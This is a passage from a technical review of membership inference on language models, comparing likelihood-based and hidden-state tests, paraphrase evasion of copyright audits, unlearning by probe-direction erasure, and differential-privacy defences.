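Researchers disagree about whether a model's hidden states hold information about its training data that its outputs lack. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that they do. A model can write the same sentence by recalling a document or by reading it in the prompt, so the paper looks for the difference in the hidden states and reports that scores computed from outputs miss it. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026) finds evidence of training in the outputs. Training on a text changes the probabilities a model gives to the text's tokens, and the paper finds that this change is much the same in models with very different internal designs.

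Both could be right, since outputs may carry a strong signal and hidden states a stronger one. It helps to first work out what each can contain in principle.

### What likelihood inherits from hidden states

A model computes a text's likelihood from the final-layer hidden states and the output weights W, so anyone who has these and the text can repeat the calculation. They can then run any likelihood-based test and get the same true and false positive rates. The best possible test on the final-layer states at all positions is therefore at least as good as the best test on likelihood.

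This guarantee does not cover probes that read only the last token, as many of those described earlier do. In the five-token example from the first section, the model predicts the fifth token from the hidden state at the fourth. It would use the hidden state at the fifth token to predict a sixth, which is not part of the text, so the final-layer value of that state does not affect the text's likelihood. The state depends on the earlier tokens, but it is a single vector and does not necessarily encode how improbable each of them was. Two texts could therefore have the same last hidden state but very different losses, in which case a likelihood score could distinguish them and no probe on that state could.

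The guarantee also applies to the best possible test, which nobody has. A text of 128 tokens in a model with 4,096-entry hidden states produces 524,288 numbers at the final layer alone. The average loss condenses these into one number, which training directly reduces. A probe trained on a few hundred labelled examples may miss a signal that is already visible in the loss.

The complete output distribution holds nearly the same information as the final hidden state. Finlayson and colleagues showed that someone who knows the unembedding matrix W and sees enough log-probabilities at a position can usually calculate the final hidden state there. Likelihood uses only the probability of one token out of perhaps 100,000, so it leaves out most of this information. Hidden states could therefore reveal more than likelihood merely because likelihood leaves out the other tokens. To show that internal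 states hold something the outputs lack, a study would have to find a signal in the earlier layers that the complete output distribution does not contain.

### When the loss is enough

Under certain assumptions, even full access to the weights adds nothing to the loss. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, treat training as a random draw of weights θ in which weights that fit the training records z₁, z₂, … better are more likely:

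P(θ | training data) ∝ exp(−(1/T) · Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ))

Here ℓ is the loss on one record, and the temperature T controls how random the result of training is. Suppose we know every training record but are unsure about one candidate, z. If z was in the data, each θ gains a factor of exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T), and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. The factors for the other records are the same in both cases and cancel when we compare them. This leaves

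P(member | θ, z) = σ( (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T + log(π / (1 − π)) )

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) and π is the share of candidates that are members. The threshold τ(z) is a kind of average of the loss on z among models that did not train on it. When the other records are unknown, the theorem averages this expression over the possible sets of them.

For example, suppose half of the candidate texts are members, and models that never saw a particular text typically have a loss of 3.0 on it. If the target model's loss on that text is 2.34, the probability of membership is 66% when T is 1, and 96% when T is 0.2, which means training is less random. If the text were easier and models that never saw it typically had a loss of 2.34, the same loss from the target model would leave the probability at 50%.

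The result supports calibration, since the loss is informative only relative to τ(z), which a tester has to estimate from other models. Sablayrolles and colleagues call access to the loss "black-box", but this report calls it grey-box. For a language model, ℓ would be the total loss over a text's tokens. If the assumptions held and τ(z) were known, the pattern of losses from token to token would add nothing to the total. Several newer attacks work much better when they use that pattern, so either their estimates of τ(z) are poor or the assumptions don't fit real training.

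Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumed distribution of weights because it applies to a special training method that takes ever smaller steps and adds carefully chosen noise. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes larger steps, and its randomness comes from which examples fall into each batch. Suri and colleagues instead assume that training has settled near a minimum where the loss is roughly quadratic, and that removing one record changes neither the loss at the minimum nor the curvature around it.

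Let g be the gradient of the loss on z, and let G be the gradient of the average loss on the other training records. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in each direction. Leaving out the terms for momentum and for a penalty on large weights, the optimal score for a training set of n records becomes

score(z) = ℓ(θ, z) − (1/η) · ( ‖H⁻¹g‖² / n + 2 (H⁻¹G) · (H⁻¹g) )

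where η is the learning rate. The vector H⁻¹g measures how strongly, and in which direction, the record z pulls on the weights. The first term in the brackets grows with the size of this pull, and the next with its alignment to the pull of the other records. The positive sign of the loss looks wrong, but Suri and colleagues show that the whole expression can be rewritten in terms of the negative loss.

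According to this theory, the loss leaves out gradients and curvature, which require the weights. This doesn't by itself justify probing hidden states. A final-layer hidden state and the token probabilities determine the gradient for the output weights, which is (p − e_y)hᵀ at each position, but they don't provide H, G or the gradients for the lower layers.

Suri and colleagues tested the full score, which they call the Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA), on very small classifiers. LiRA, the main competing attack, uses only the target model's outputs but compares them with those of 127 other models. Each cell gives the AUC and the TPR at 1% FPR.

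| Data | Model | Loss | LiRA | IHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, shopping records | Two layers, 32 hidden units | 0.531 / 1.0% | 0.644 / 4.7% | 0.703 / 13.7% |
| MNIST, odd or even digits | Logistic regression | 0.500 / 1.0% | 0.568 / 2.8% | 0.542 / 2.6% |
| FashionMNIST, pictures of clothing | Two layers, 6 hidden units | 0.507 / 1.0% | 0.578 / 3.0% | 0.594 / 4.1% |

IHA clearly leads only on the shopping records. Suri and colleagues chose the digit task partly because its loss should fit their quadratic assumption well, but LiRA did better there.

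IHA also assumes that the tester knows every other training record, and it performs much worse without that knowledge. Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to an output-based attack to isolate the benefit of seeing the weights. On a smaller version of Purchase-100, that attack reached an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for IHA. This is the right kind of control, but the output-based attack was weak, because LiRA reached 0.767 without knowing the other records. The benefit of seeing the weights may therefore be closer to 0.02 in AUC than to 0.05.

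Applying IHA to language models would be difficult because the Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries. Approximations that avoid storing it lost almost no accuracy in these experiments, but the models were tiny.

### LiRA and the likelihood ratio

LiRA, short for Likelihood Ratio Attack, estimates how a model's output on a particular record would look with and without training on it. Carlini and colleagues train many reference models, half of them on sets that include the record. For each model, they take the probability p of the correct answer and compute φ = log(p / (1 − p)), which is roughly normally distributed. This gives a mean and a variance for the models that trained on the record and for those that did not. The score is the ratio of the two normal densities at the target model's own value of φ:

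Λ(z) = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

Suppose the target model gives the correct answer a probability of about 97%, so φ is 3.5. For one record, φ averages 4 in reference models trained on it and 2 in those that weren't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The ratio is then about 2.7, which favours membership. For an easier record with averages of 6 and 4, the same φ gives a ratio of 0.05, which is strong evidence against membership. A single threshold on the loss would treat the two records alike.

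By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood ratio is the best possible test at any fixed false positive rate (FPR). But the lemma applies to the ratio for everything the tester observes. A tester who has the model's weights would need the ratio for all the weights jointly, which nobody can calculate, so LiRA uses one output instead.

LiRA can still be improved using only the model's outputs. Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, point out that LiRA applies one threshold to every record, although the ratios of different records are not on a common scale. From each record's log-ratio, they subtract the log-ratios of random records that were not in the training set, then convert each difference into a p-value and combine the p-values. They report that this raises the true-positive rate by more than 25% at low false-positive rates.

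LiRA has done less well on text than on pictures. Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for 20 passes on half of a set of one million sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. LiRA's guesses were right 65.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for guesses based on the loss alone. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA found 1.4% of the members, compared with 27.6% on CIFAR-100. Watson and colleagues' simpler calibration method found 1.1% on the same text.

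### Likelihood after pretraining

The weak results on pretrained language models could mean that most tests are too simple, or that one pass over a huge corpus leaves little to detect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this by training more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models on web text. They drew each training set at random from a pool twice its size, which rules out distribution shift. They applied LiRA to the loss on each text, with 128 reference models per attack.

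| Weights in the model | AUC after one pass |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

These AUCs are clearly above chance but all below 0.7. More reference models would not help much, since going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. The table shows no steady trend with model size, partly because the larger models trained on more text. When Hayes and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger models had higher true positive rates.

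Repetition makes membership easier to detect. The AUC for a 140-million-weight model rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. A 44-million-weight model had an AUC of 0.620 when trained for one pass over its whole training set and 0.744 when trained for two passes over half of it, which takes the same amount of computation.

Even the strongest positives were unreliable. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest for the 140-million-weight model, 713 were members. Half of the pool were members; if only 1% had been, about 2% of these positives would have been correct. Results for individual texts also varied with the order of the training batches and the choice of target model, and for many texts the chance of correctly identifying a member was close to 50%.

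Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on how well attacks that use less compute can do in this setting. The bound is plausible for attacks that reduce each text to one loss value, but it doesn't apply to tests that use the losses of individual tokens or the hidden states. An AUC of 0.9 from a hidden-state detector on the same models would be strong evidence that hidden states reveal more than a text's total loss does.

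Token-by-token losses may already offer more. Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, start from the idea that memory matters most where the preceding text gives little help. After the sentence "The important thing is not to stop questioning," the word "Curiosity" is hard to predict unless the model has learned the quotation. Their attack, CAMIA, extracts several signals from the sequence of losses:

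- the average loss over the first part of the text, where context is scarce
- how quickly the loss falls from token to token
- the share of tokens with a low loss
- how irregular the sequence of losses is
- how much the loss falls when the model reads the text a second time, which helps more with unfamiliar text

CAMIA compares each of the candidate's signals with the same signal on known non-members. If 3% of the non-members look at least as much like members as the candidate, the candidate's p-value for that signal is 0.03. The attack then combines the p-values, for example by adding them. It needs no reference models or known members.

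On scientific papers in MIMIR, CAMIA identified 32% of the members at an FPR of 1% with Pythia-2.8B, compared with 20.1% for the best earlier attack. As in the AttenMIA tests, the earlier attack's high score suggests a filtered version of MIMIR, and the filtering could also have inflated CAMIA's gain. One of CAMIA's adjustments divides the loss by the share of distinct tokens in the text, and on computer code this raised the TPR for a small Pythia model from 23.1% to 63.4%. Because that share depends only on the text, it might separate members from non-members in the filtered data without any model, which could be tested by using it alone as the score.

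### Likelihood after fine-tuning

A tester studying a fine-tuned model may also have the base model, which is the version from before fine-tuning. The base model's loss on each text is a natural estimate of how hard that text is to predict.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, examined which parts of a text carry the signal. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B for three passes over 10,000 educational texts and measured how much the loss fell on each token. The average fall was 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members. The largest falls were about equally common in both groups, because they occurred on terms frequent throughout the subject. A few such tokens can dominate a text's average and hide the difference between the groups.

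Chen and colleagues' attack slides a short window along the text and counts the windows in which the fine-tuned model has a lower loss than the base model, which is evidence that the text was in the fine-tuning data. Suppose the loss on five tokens falls by 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. The average fall is 0.14, and the loss is lower in all four two-token windows. In another text, the falls are −0.2, −0.1, −0.2, 3.0 and −0.1. The average is higher, at 0.48, because of one token, but the loss is lower in only two of the four windows. Across eleven datasets, the attack used only token losses from the two models and had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack. Its average true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 14.6%, compared with 5.2%.

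Ilić and colleagues' attack, LT-MIA, trains a neural network with fewer than 500,000 weights to predict membership. The network's input is a sequence with 154 numbers for each token, collected from the fine-tuned model and the base model. These include both models' losses, the logit and rank of the actual token, and the 20 highest and 20 lowest logits.

Anyone can produce the labels by fine-tuning a public model and recording which texts went in. Ilić and colleagues trained the classifier using ten models they had fine-tuned on three collections of text. All ten were transformers, the attention-based design behind most language models. They then tested the classifier on other datasets and other models, including Mamba, which has no attention, and RWKV and RecurrentGemma, which rely mainly on other mechanisms.

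| Test | Transformers | Mamba | RWKV | RecurrentGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.622 | 0.867 | 0.786 | 0.860 |
| Loss compared with base model | 0.760 | 0.892 | 0.915 | 0.800 |
| EZ-MIA | 0.887 | 0.931 | 0.971 | 0.915 |
| LT-MIA | 0.908 | 0.963 | 0.972 | 0.936 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, LT-MIA identified 37.5% of members on the transformers, 56.9% on Mamba and 59.3% on RWKV. It also worked on new datasets, so the classifier probably did not just learn the topics of its training texts. Variety in the training examples mattered more than their number. With 18,000 training examples in total, the AUC on new combinations of model and dataset was 0.860 when the examples came from 30 combinations and 0.796 when they came from one.

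EZ-MIA, an untrained score, nearly matches LT-MIA. It adds up the changes in probability at positions where the fine-tuned model predicts the wrong token. On transformers, comparing the loss with the base model's raised the AUC by 0.138, switching to EZ-MIA added another 0.127, and the trained classifier added only 0.021. Most of the improvement over plain loss came from using the base model and a better statistic.

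Ilić and colleagues conclude that memorisation leaves its signature in the output distribution and not in the computation. Their results show that outputs are enough for accurate detection after fine-tuning, across several designs. But they didn't test hidden states, so they can't rule out that hidden states would add information. LT-MIA also draws on far more information than likelihood, since it assumes access to all the logits at each position. By the earlier argument, that is almost the same as access to the final-layer hidden states.

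### Three levels of access on one task

Yu and colleagues compared outputs and hidden states on the same task. They were interested in systems that retrieve a document and add it to the prompt, where it is hard to tell whether the model uses the document or its memory. They ran nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on Wikipedia passages, once with the passage in the prompt and once without it, and measured the difference in three ways:

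- **Generated text:** a separate encoder measures how similar the two continuations are.
- **Token probabilities:** the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the passage changes the distribution over the next token.
- **Hidden states:** at each selected layer ℓ, the score is (h_ℓ,with − h_ℓ,without) · v_ℓ, the shift in the last token's hidden state along a direction v_ℓ.

The direction is the one along which these shifts vary most, so finding it requires no labels. A logistic classifier then learns from labelled passages to predict whether a passage was in the training data. Its average AUC was 0.579 with output features, taken from the generated text and token probabilities, and 0.833 with hidden-state features. Combining the two raised it only to 0.836. The best untrained likelihood score for each model had an average AUC of 0.572.

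Much of the gap between hidden states and outputs may reflect how many numbers the classifier received from each. According to the formal definitions, the two output levels supply one number each, while the hidden states supply between 9 and 23. When Yu and colleagues averaged the hidden-state scores into one number, the AUC fell to 0.567, slightly below that of the outputs. A two-number summary reached 0.615. The best single layer reached 0.700, though picking the best of several layers inflates that figure.

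Another of their comparisons supports the same conclusion. The logit lens applies a model's output layer to the hidden states of every layer to get a distribution over tokens from each. Scores based on how these distributions changed when the passage was in the prompt had an average AUC of 0.859 on three models, compared with 0.910 for the hidden-state scores. The logit lens requires the weights, so this isn't a test on ordinary outputs, but the result shows that token distributions can carry a strong signal in this task when the classifier gets one number from each layer.

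It is also doubtful that the signal reflects membership. The passages come from WikiMIA, where a blind baseline reaches an AUC of 0.987, as Chang and colleagues note. The classifier may therefore be separating older topics from newer ones. When Yu and colleagues matched members with non-members on similar topics, the AUC stayed between 0.73 and 0.92 on the three models they tested. Broad topic is therefore a less likely explanation, but the matched passages still differ in date.

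On MIMIR, the AUC of the hidden-state scores fell to between 0.485 and 0.552. Yu and colleagues attribute this to members and non-members coming from different collections. But both groups in MIMIR come from the Pile, and a difference in source would normally make them easier to separate. The labels also may not match these models' training data, as with memTrace on LLaMA, so even a perfect membership test could score 0.5. The drop is consistent with the WikiMIA signal coming from dates, but doesn't prove that explanation.

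### What a fair comparison would need

Studies of hidden states often compare a trained probe with an untrained score such as the average loss. The probe can use any difference that the labels reveal, while the loss formula is fixed in advance. When the probe does better, the reason could be the hidden states, the labels or the larger number of features. LT-MIA scored 0.908 on transformers, against 0.622 for plain loss, without using hidden states, so a large lead over loss is not enough to show that hidden states help.

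A fair comparison would give both sides the same texts, the same labels and equally flexible classifiers, with equal effort spent on tuning each. If the output-based test may consult the base model, the hidden-state test should receive the base model's hidden states too. A study could then add information in steps:

| Add to the classifier's input | What an improvement would show |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the actual tokens, instead of their average | The average hides useful patterns |
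| Log-probabilities of all other tokens | Likelihood discards useful information |
| Final-layer hidden states at all positions | The classifier finds the same information easier to use in this form |
| Hidden states from earlier layers | Internal states may hold information that the outputs lack |

The third step is a useful check because, in principle, it adds almost no new information. If it raises the AUC by 0.05, a similar gain from the earlier layers could also come from information that is easier for the probe to use, not new. Like any probing study, this one would also need a random split and a control model.

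On fine-tuned models, NART's AUCs of 0.965 to 0.999 are higher than LT-MIA's average of 0.908 on transformers, but the models, datasets and number of passes differ. Tan and colleagues compared NART mainly with untrained likelihood scores, so its lead over those scores can't be credited to hidden states alone. Running LT-MIA on the same fine-tuned models as NART would be a much stronger test.

After pretraining, the hidden-state results range from 0.540 for the probe with planted members to 0.974 for NART. The high figures, including memTrace's average of 0.85, come from experiments without the controls needed to show that they reflect membership. The models trained by Hayes and colleagues would suit a direct comparison, because each was trained on a random selection of texts. Every text was also included in the training data of only some of the models, so a detector could be trained on some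 models and tested on the rest.

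## What are these scores good for as privacy signals, and can the signal be removed?

A developer auditing its own model already knows which records it trained on. It runs membership tests to estimate what an outsider could learn, so a wrong guess about one record does no harm. It can also set aside a random sample before training and train reference models, which makes its test fairer than most outsiders could manage. The detection rate at a very low false-positive rate is the most important result, because a low average success rate can hide a few people whose records are easy to identify.

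A person who wants to know whether a model was trained on their voice recording or medical note is in a much weaker position. They need an answer about that exact record or a close copy, and they rarely have labelled examples. If few of the records people ask about were in the training data, most positive results can be wrong even at a false-positive rate of 1%, as in the earlier base-rate example.

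*AudioTrace* (2026) tests whether audio language models trained on a given recording, and distinguishes this from auditing a whole collection. Auditing a collection is easier because weak signals add up. Suppose a test has an AUC of only 0.55 on single articles, and a publisher compares 500 published articles with 500 similar ones it never released. If the scores are normally distributed, the published articles will average about 0.18 standard deviations higher, which is 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 400 comparisons. But a difference in date or style between the two groups adds up in the same way.

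A copyright claimant usually cares whether the model trained on any version of the work, so it may not be an error for the score to respond to near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues' study of near-duplicates recommends that auditors state which question they are answering, and give no verdict on whether the model trained on the exact record when they can't rule out near-duplicates. The claimant also needs a very low false-positive rate and a score that still works if the developer has tried to defeat it.

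Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen records. When familiarity scores test whether this worked, missing a remaining trace and declaring the deletion complete is a worse error than a false alarm. The right comparison is a model trained without those records, because similar training material can keep a record's score high even after the record's own influence is gone.

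### Membership scores as evidence in court

*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dispute between a prosecutor and an accused developer. The prosecutor submits a text and a membership score. The judge cannot see the training data and has to rely on a fixed threshold. The developer may have reworded its training data in advance, so a score is useful as evidence only if it remains reliable after rewording.

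To test this, the researchers wrote a program called SAGE. It leaves headings, citations and code alone, gets three rewrites of each prose section from a language model, and keeps the one that best balances similar meaning with different wording. It compares meanings using the sparse-autoencoder features of a separate model. A harsher version, SAGE-R, also removes the headings and replaces names, numbers and dates with placeholders.

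Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B on either the original or the rewritten texts from five parts of MIMIR, and always tested with the originals. They used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Each cell gives the AUC and the TPR at 1% FPR, averaged over the five parts.

| Test | Trained on originals | Trained on SAGE text | Trained on SAGE-R text |
|---|---|---|---|
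| Average loss | 0.669 / 3.3% | 0.574 / 1.7% | 0.533 / 1.0% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.634 / 3.4% | 0.552 / 1.8% | 0.522 / 1.1% |
| Loss compared with a reference model | 0.882 / 17.2% | 0.705 / 5.8% | 0.596 / 2.4% |
| Bag of words, no model | 0.512 / 0.9% | 0.512 / 0.9% | 0.512 / 0.9% |

Both controls, the blind baseline and the membership tests on the model before fine-tuning, were near chance, so the drop across each row comes from the rewording. But some signal remained after rewording, with AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 when Ertan and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

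If a model was trained only on the rewritten text, a low score for the original is correct, because that exact record was not in the training data. The score is a false negative only for a claimant who objects to any use of the work. Whether a thorough rewording still uses protected expression is a legal question that no one can settle with a score.

The evidence that the models learned the same content from SAGE's paraphrases is weaker. Ertan and colleagues had language models grade each fine-tuned model's answers. Fine-tuning on the original text raised the average grade by less than 3 points, while fine-tuning on the paraphrases raised it by at least 5. A measure of retained knowledge should not favour the paraphrases, so the grades probably also reflect style.

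None of the tests used hidden states. NART would be a natural candidate, since it still detected paraphrases of texts its target models had trained on. Ertan and colleagues suggest another option, scoring many paraphrases of the disputed work and combining the results. For now, documents may be better evidence. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model.

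### How serious is the threat to privacy?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that researchers have overstated the danger. They examined 13 well-known attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and set five conditions for a real threat:

- Membership would reveal something sensitive about an identifiable person.
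- The model is not overfitted, meaning that its accuracy on training data is at most 10 percentage points above its accuracy on new data.
- The model's accuracy is within 5% of the best available.
- At least 95% of positives are correct when one candidate in ten is a member.
- The attack costs much less than training the model did.

Only 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information avoided overfitting, and 12 of 50 used a competitive model. Sixteen of the 61 met the standard for correct positives. Eight of the 13 attacks required a lot of computation, mostly because they train several extra models. No attack met all four of these conditions.

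The 95% standard is hard to meet. On shopping records, LiRA found 4.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, so 98% of its positives are correct if half of the candidates are members, but only 82% if one in ten are. At that lower rate, no test with an FPR of 1% could meet the standard, because even if it found every member, only 92% of its positives would be correct. LiRA did meet the standard on CIFAR-10, where it found 2.2% of members at an FPR of 0.001%, so an attack like this can reliably identify a very small share of members.

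Jebreel and colleagues also describe a paradox in using membership to learn private attributes. Suppose an attacker knows someone's age and postcode and wants to learn their diagnosis from a hospital's model. If the training data covers only part of the population, the matching record could belong to someone else, and if it covers everyone, learning that a person is in it reveals nothing new. This argument works for tables with a few attributes per person, but less well for a photograph or a long private letter, which can identify its subject even when the data doesn't cover everyone. It also doesn't cover cases like the earlier cancer example, where membership alone reveals the diagnosis, although the review lists this kind of disclosure.

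The review shows that published experiments have not established a realistic threat from these attacks, but it does not show that the threat is small. Many experiments failed a condition because researchers attacked small, overfitted models, and for others the necessary figures are missing. An employer or insurer might also act on a suspicion well below 95%. The review leaves language models for future work.

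### Finding a direction for memorised text

Developers usually check unlearning by giving the model the opening words of a passage and seeing whether it still completes the passage. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) looked in the hidden states for traces that this check would miss.

A probe trained on one memorised passage and one control could tell them apart by their words alone, so Rupa and Andy wrote a control in the same style for each of several memorised passages. For example, the MIT software licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its control begins "Permission is explicitly denied". They placed 24 neutral openings before each text to get varied examples. Then they fitted a logistic probe to the last token's hidden states for all pairs but one and tested it on the remaining pair, holding out each pair in turn.

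Even two unmemorised paraphrases can be easy to tell apart, so they subtracted the accuracy of the same procedure on two sets of controls:

memorisation gap = accuracy(memorised against control) − accuracy(control against second control)

At the last layer of Pythia-70M, this gives a gap of 0.992 − 0.455 = 0.537. The average gap over all layers was 0.35 in Pythia-70M, 0.19 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 in Mistral-7B.

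These figures are based on five to eight passages per model, mostly licences and other boilerplate. Part of the gap comes from the texts themselves. A version of Pythia-70M with random weights, which has memorised nothing, had an average gap of 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model on the same passages. The difference between the two models was clearest in the last layer, where the gap was slightly negative for the untrained model and 0.241 for the trained one.

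A larger test used 30 documents from the Pile that Pythia-70M reproduces almost perfectly, and the gap peaked at 0.413. The controls also came from the Pile, so the model had trained on both groups. The direction therefore separates text the model can reproduce from text it cannot, and does not indicate whether a text was in the training data. It may also partly reflect how predictable a text is, since 28 of the 30 documents came from GitHub, which contains much repetitive text. When Rupa and Andy matched the vocabulary of memorised and control texts, the probe's accuracy was only 0.59 to 0.73.

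### Erasing the direction

The simplest way to erase a direction w of length 1 is to subtract each hidden state's position along it:

h_new = h − (h · w) w

The earlier hidden state (3, 1) has position 3.0 along the direction (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting 3.0 times the direction leaves (0.6, −0.8), whose position is zero. The same operation at the fourth layer of Pythia-70M cut the memorisation gap there from 0.643 to 0.161. However, the model still reproduced the passages, with log-probabilities at most 0.116 lower per token, and later layers partly restored the signal.

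Probe-geometry alignment (PGA) trains the model instead, by minimising

loss on ordinary text + λ · average of (w · (h_memorised − h_control))²

over all pairs and selected layers. The second term pulls the memorised and control texts together along w and leaves other directions free. The direction shifts as the model changes, so Rupa and Andy refitted it every 25 steps. They compared PGA with four published unlearning methods on Pythia-70M:

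| Method | Fall in log-probability of memorised text, per token | Perplexity on other text | Corrected accuracy of a fresh probe, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0 | 191 | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent on the text | 62.22 | 10,199 | 0.929 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 18.99 | 491 | 0.929 |
| Misdirecting hidden states (RMU) | 0.02 | 285 | 0.857 |
| Training the model to refuse | 1.05 | 241 | 0.929 |
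| PGA | 3.25 | 216 | 1.000 |

PGA made the memorised text much less likely, and perplexity on other text rose by only 13%. On Mistral-7B, the memorised text's log-probability fell by 2.63 per token, but perplexity on other text doubled.

The fresh probe's raw accuracy for PGA was 0.000, but Rupa and Andy report it as 1.000 because they use whichever is larger, the accuracy or 1 minus the accuracy. A probe that is always wrong would be perfect if its answers were reversed, so accuracy below the chance level of 0.5 doesn't mean that the signal has gone.

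The probe's errors could also come from testing it on each pair after fitting it to the others. Suppose PGA leaves three pairs with differences of +2, −1 and −1 along some axis, which average zero. If we leave out the first pair, the other two average −1, which is the wrong sign for it. If we leave out either of the others, the remaining pairs average +0.5, which is also the wrong sign. The probe fails on every pair, even though neither direction along the axis would get all three right. Testing the reversed probe on memorised passages that PGA never used would show which explanation is correct.

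The correction also inflates weak results. With seven passages, a probe that has learned nothing averages 0.656 after correction, and the best of five layers reaches 0.929 in at least 5% of label shuffles. So the last column of the table is weak evidence that any of these methods left the signal intact.

Rupa and Andy also tried eight kinds of classifier on the last token's hidden state. The best had a corrected accuracy of 0.955 before PGA and 0.896 after it. When the classifiers used the average hidden state over all tokens, which PGA had not targeted, the best reached 0.979. Extending PGA to these averages lowered a newly trained linear probe's score to 0.548 at the third layer, but the best non-linear classifier at that layer still reached 0.789. The extension also raised perplexity on other text by a further 38%.

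### Why hiding one direction is not deletion

A signal can lie along several directions. In the earlier whitening example, two axes together gave an AUC of 0.93. Erasing the better axis would leave an AUC of 0.64, still above the 0.5 expected by chance, and a new probe would detect the remaining signal. Rupa and Andy saw this in a small transformer they had trained to recite nine secrets. Editing the weights that stored the secrets stopped the recitation, but a fresh probe still scored 1.000. Removing 30 directions at every layer then lowered the probe's score to 0.656 but raised perplexity from 1.90 to 8.67.

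Their best evidence that a trace of a secret can remain after a model has almost stopped reciting it comes from a comparison with a clean model. They trained a second small transformer on the same prompts with random continuations, so that it never stored a secret, and then trained the first model to imitate it. The first model's probability of reciting a secret fell from 98% to 0.003%, and its perplexity did not get worse. A newly trained probe still scored 0.922 on the first model, but no more than 0.661 at any layer of the clean model.

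Further training can also bring hidden information back. In another experiment on a small transformer, an edited model recovered its secret after one to three training steps on it. Rupa and Andy report no matching figure for a model that had never learned the secret, so the fast recovery may partly reflect how easily a small model learns a short string.

A chance-level probe result along a known direction doesn't prove that a text has been deleted from the model either. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it could recite a new secret, then applied the probe they had fitted to naturally memorised text. The probe classified the secret no better than chance at nearly every layer, so an auditor relying on it would have missed the secret.

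Editing the weights comes closer to deletion, but useful abilities may depend on the same weights. *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the curvature of the loss around a trained model to separate directions in weight space that mainly support memorisation from those that support general computation. Goodfire reports that removing the memorisation directions preserves reasoning, but that some other abilities, including mathematics, seem to rely on them.

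### Defences during training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε limits the effect of the record, and δ is a small allowance for failure. To see what this means for membership inference, let D contain the record and D′ leave it out, and let S be all the models on which a given test would flag the record. The two probabilities are then the test's TPR and FPR, so

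TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

If δ is negligible and the FPR is 1%, the TPR can be at most 2.7% when ε is 1 and 20% when ε is 3. When ε is 5, the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the TPR. The bound applies to every possible test, including probes on hidden states, because anyone with the weights can compute the hidden states.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record at a time. If the data contains five copies of a letter, removing them all means applying the inequality five times, which turns ε into 5ε. Differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from learning what many records have in common, so similar material can still score as familiar.

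In practice, developers shorten each example's gradient if it exceeds a set length, then add random noise before updating the weights. Jebreel and colleagues argue that adding enough noise for a meaningful ε makes models significantly less accurate. They instead recommend ordinary measures against overfitting, which offer no formal guarantee but often preserve or even improve accuracy.

Limiting the length of hidden states targets one of the geometric scores directly. Fang and Kim (2024), in *Representation Magnitude Has a Liability to Privacy Vulnerability*, suggest that image classifiers lengthen the vectors of training pictures as a shortcut to confident answers. Their defence sets a minimum length r₁ and a maximum length r₂ for the vector that enters the output layer:

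- if ‖h‖ < r₁, replace h with r₁h / ‖h‖
- if ‖h‖ > r₂, replace h with r₂h / ‖h‖
- otherwise, leave h unchanged

With length limits of 1 and 2, the vector (3, 1) becomes about (1.90, 0.63), which has length 2 and the same direction. The output layer could offset the limit with larger weights, so Fang and Kim also normalise those weights. They report better privacy with no loss of generalisation. But because the limit doesn't change a vector's direction, a probe could still use any membership signal in that direction.

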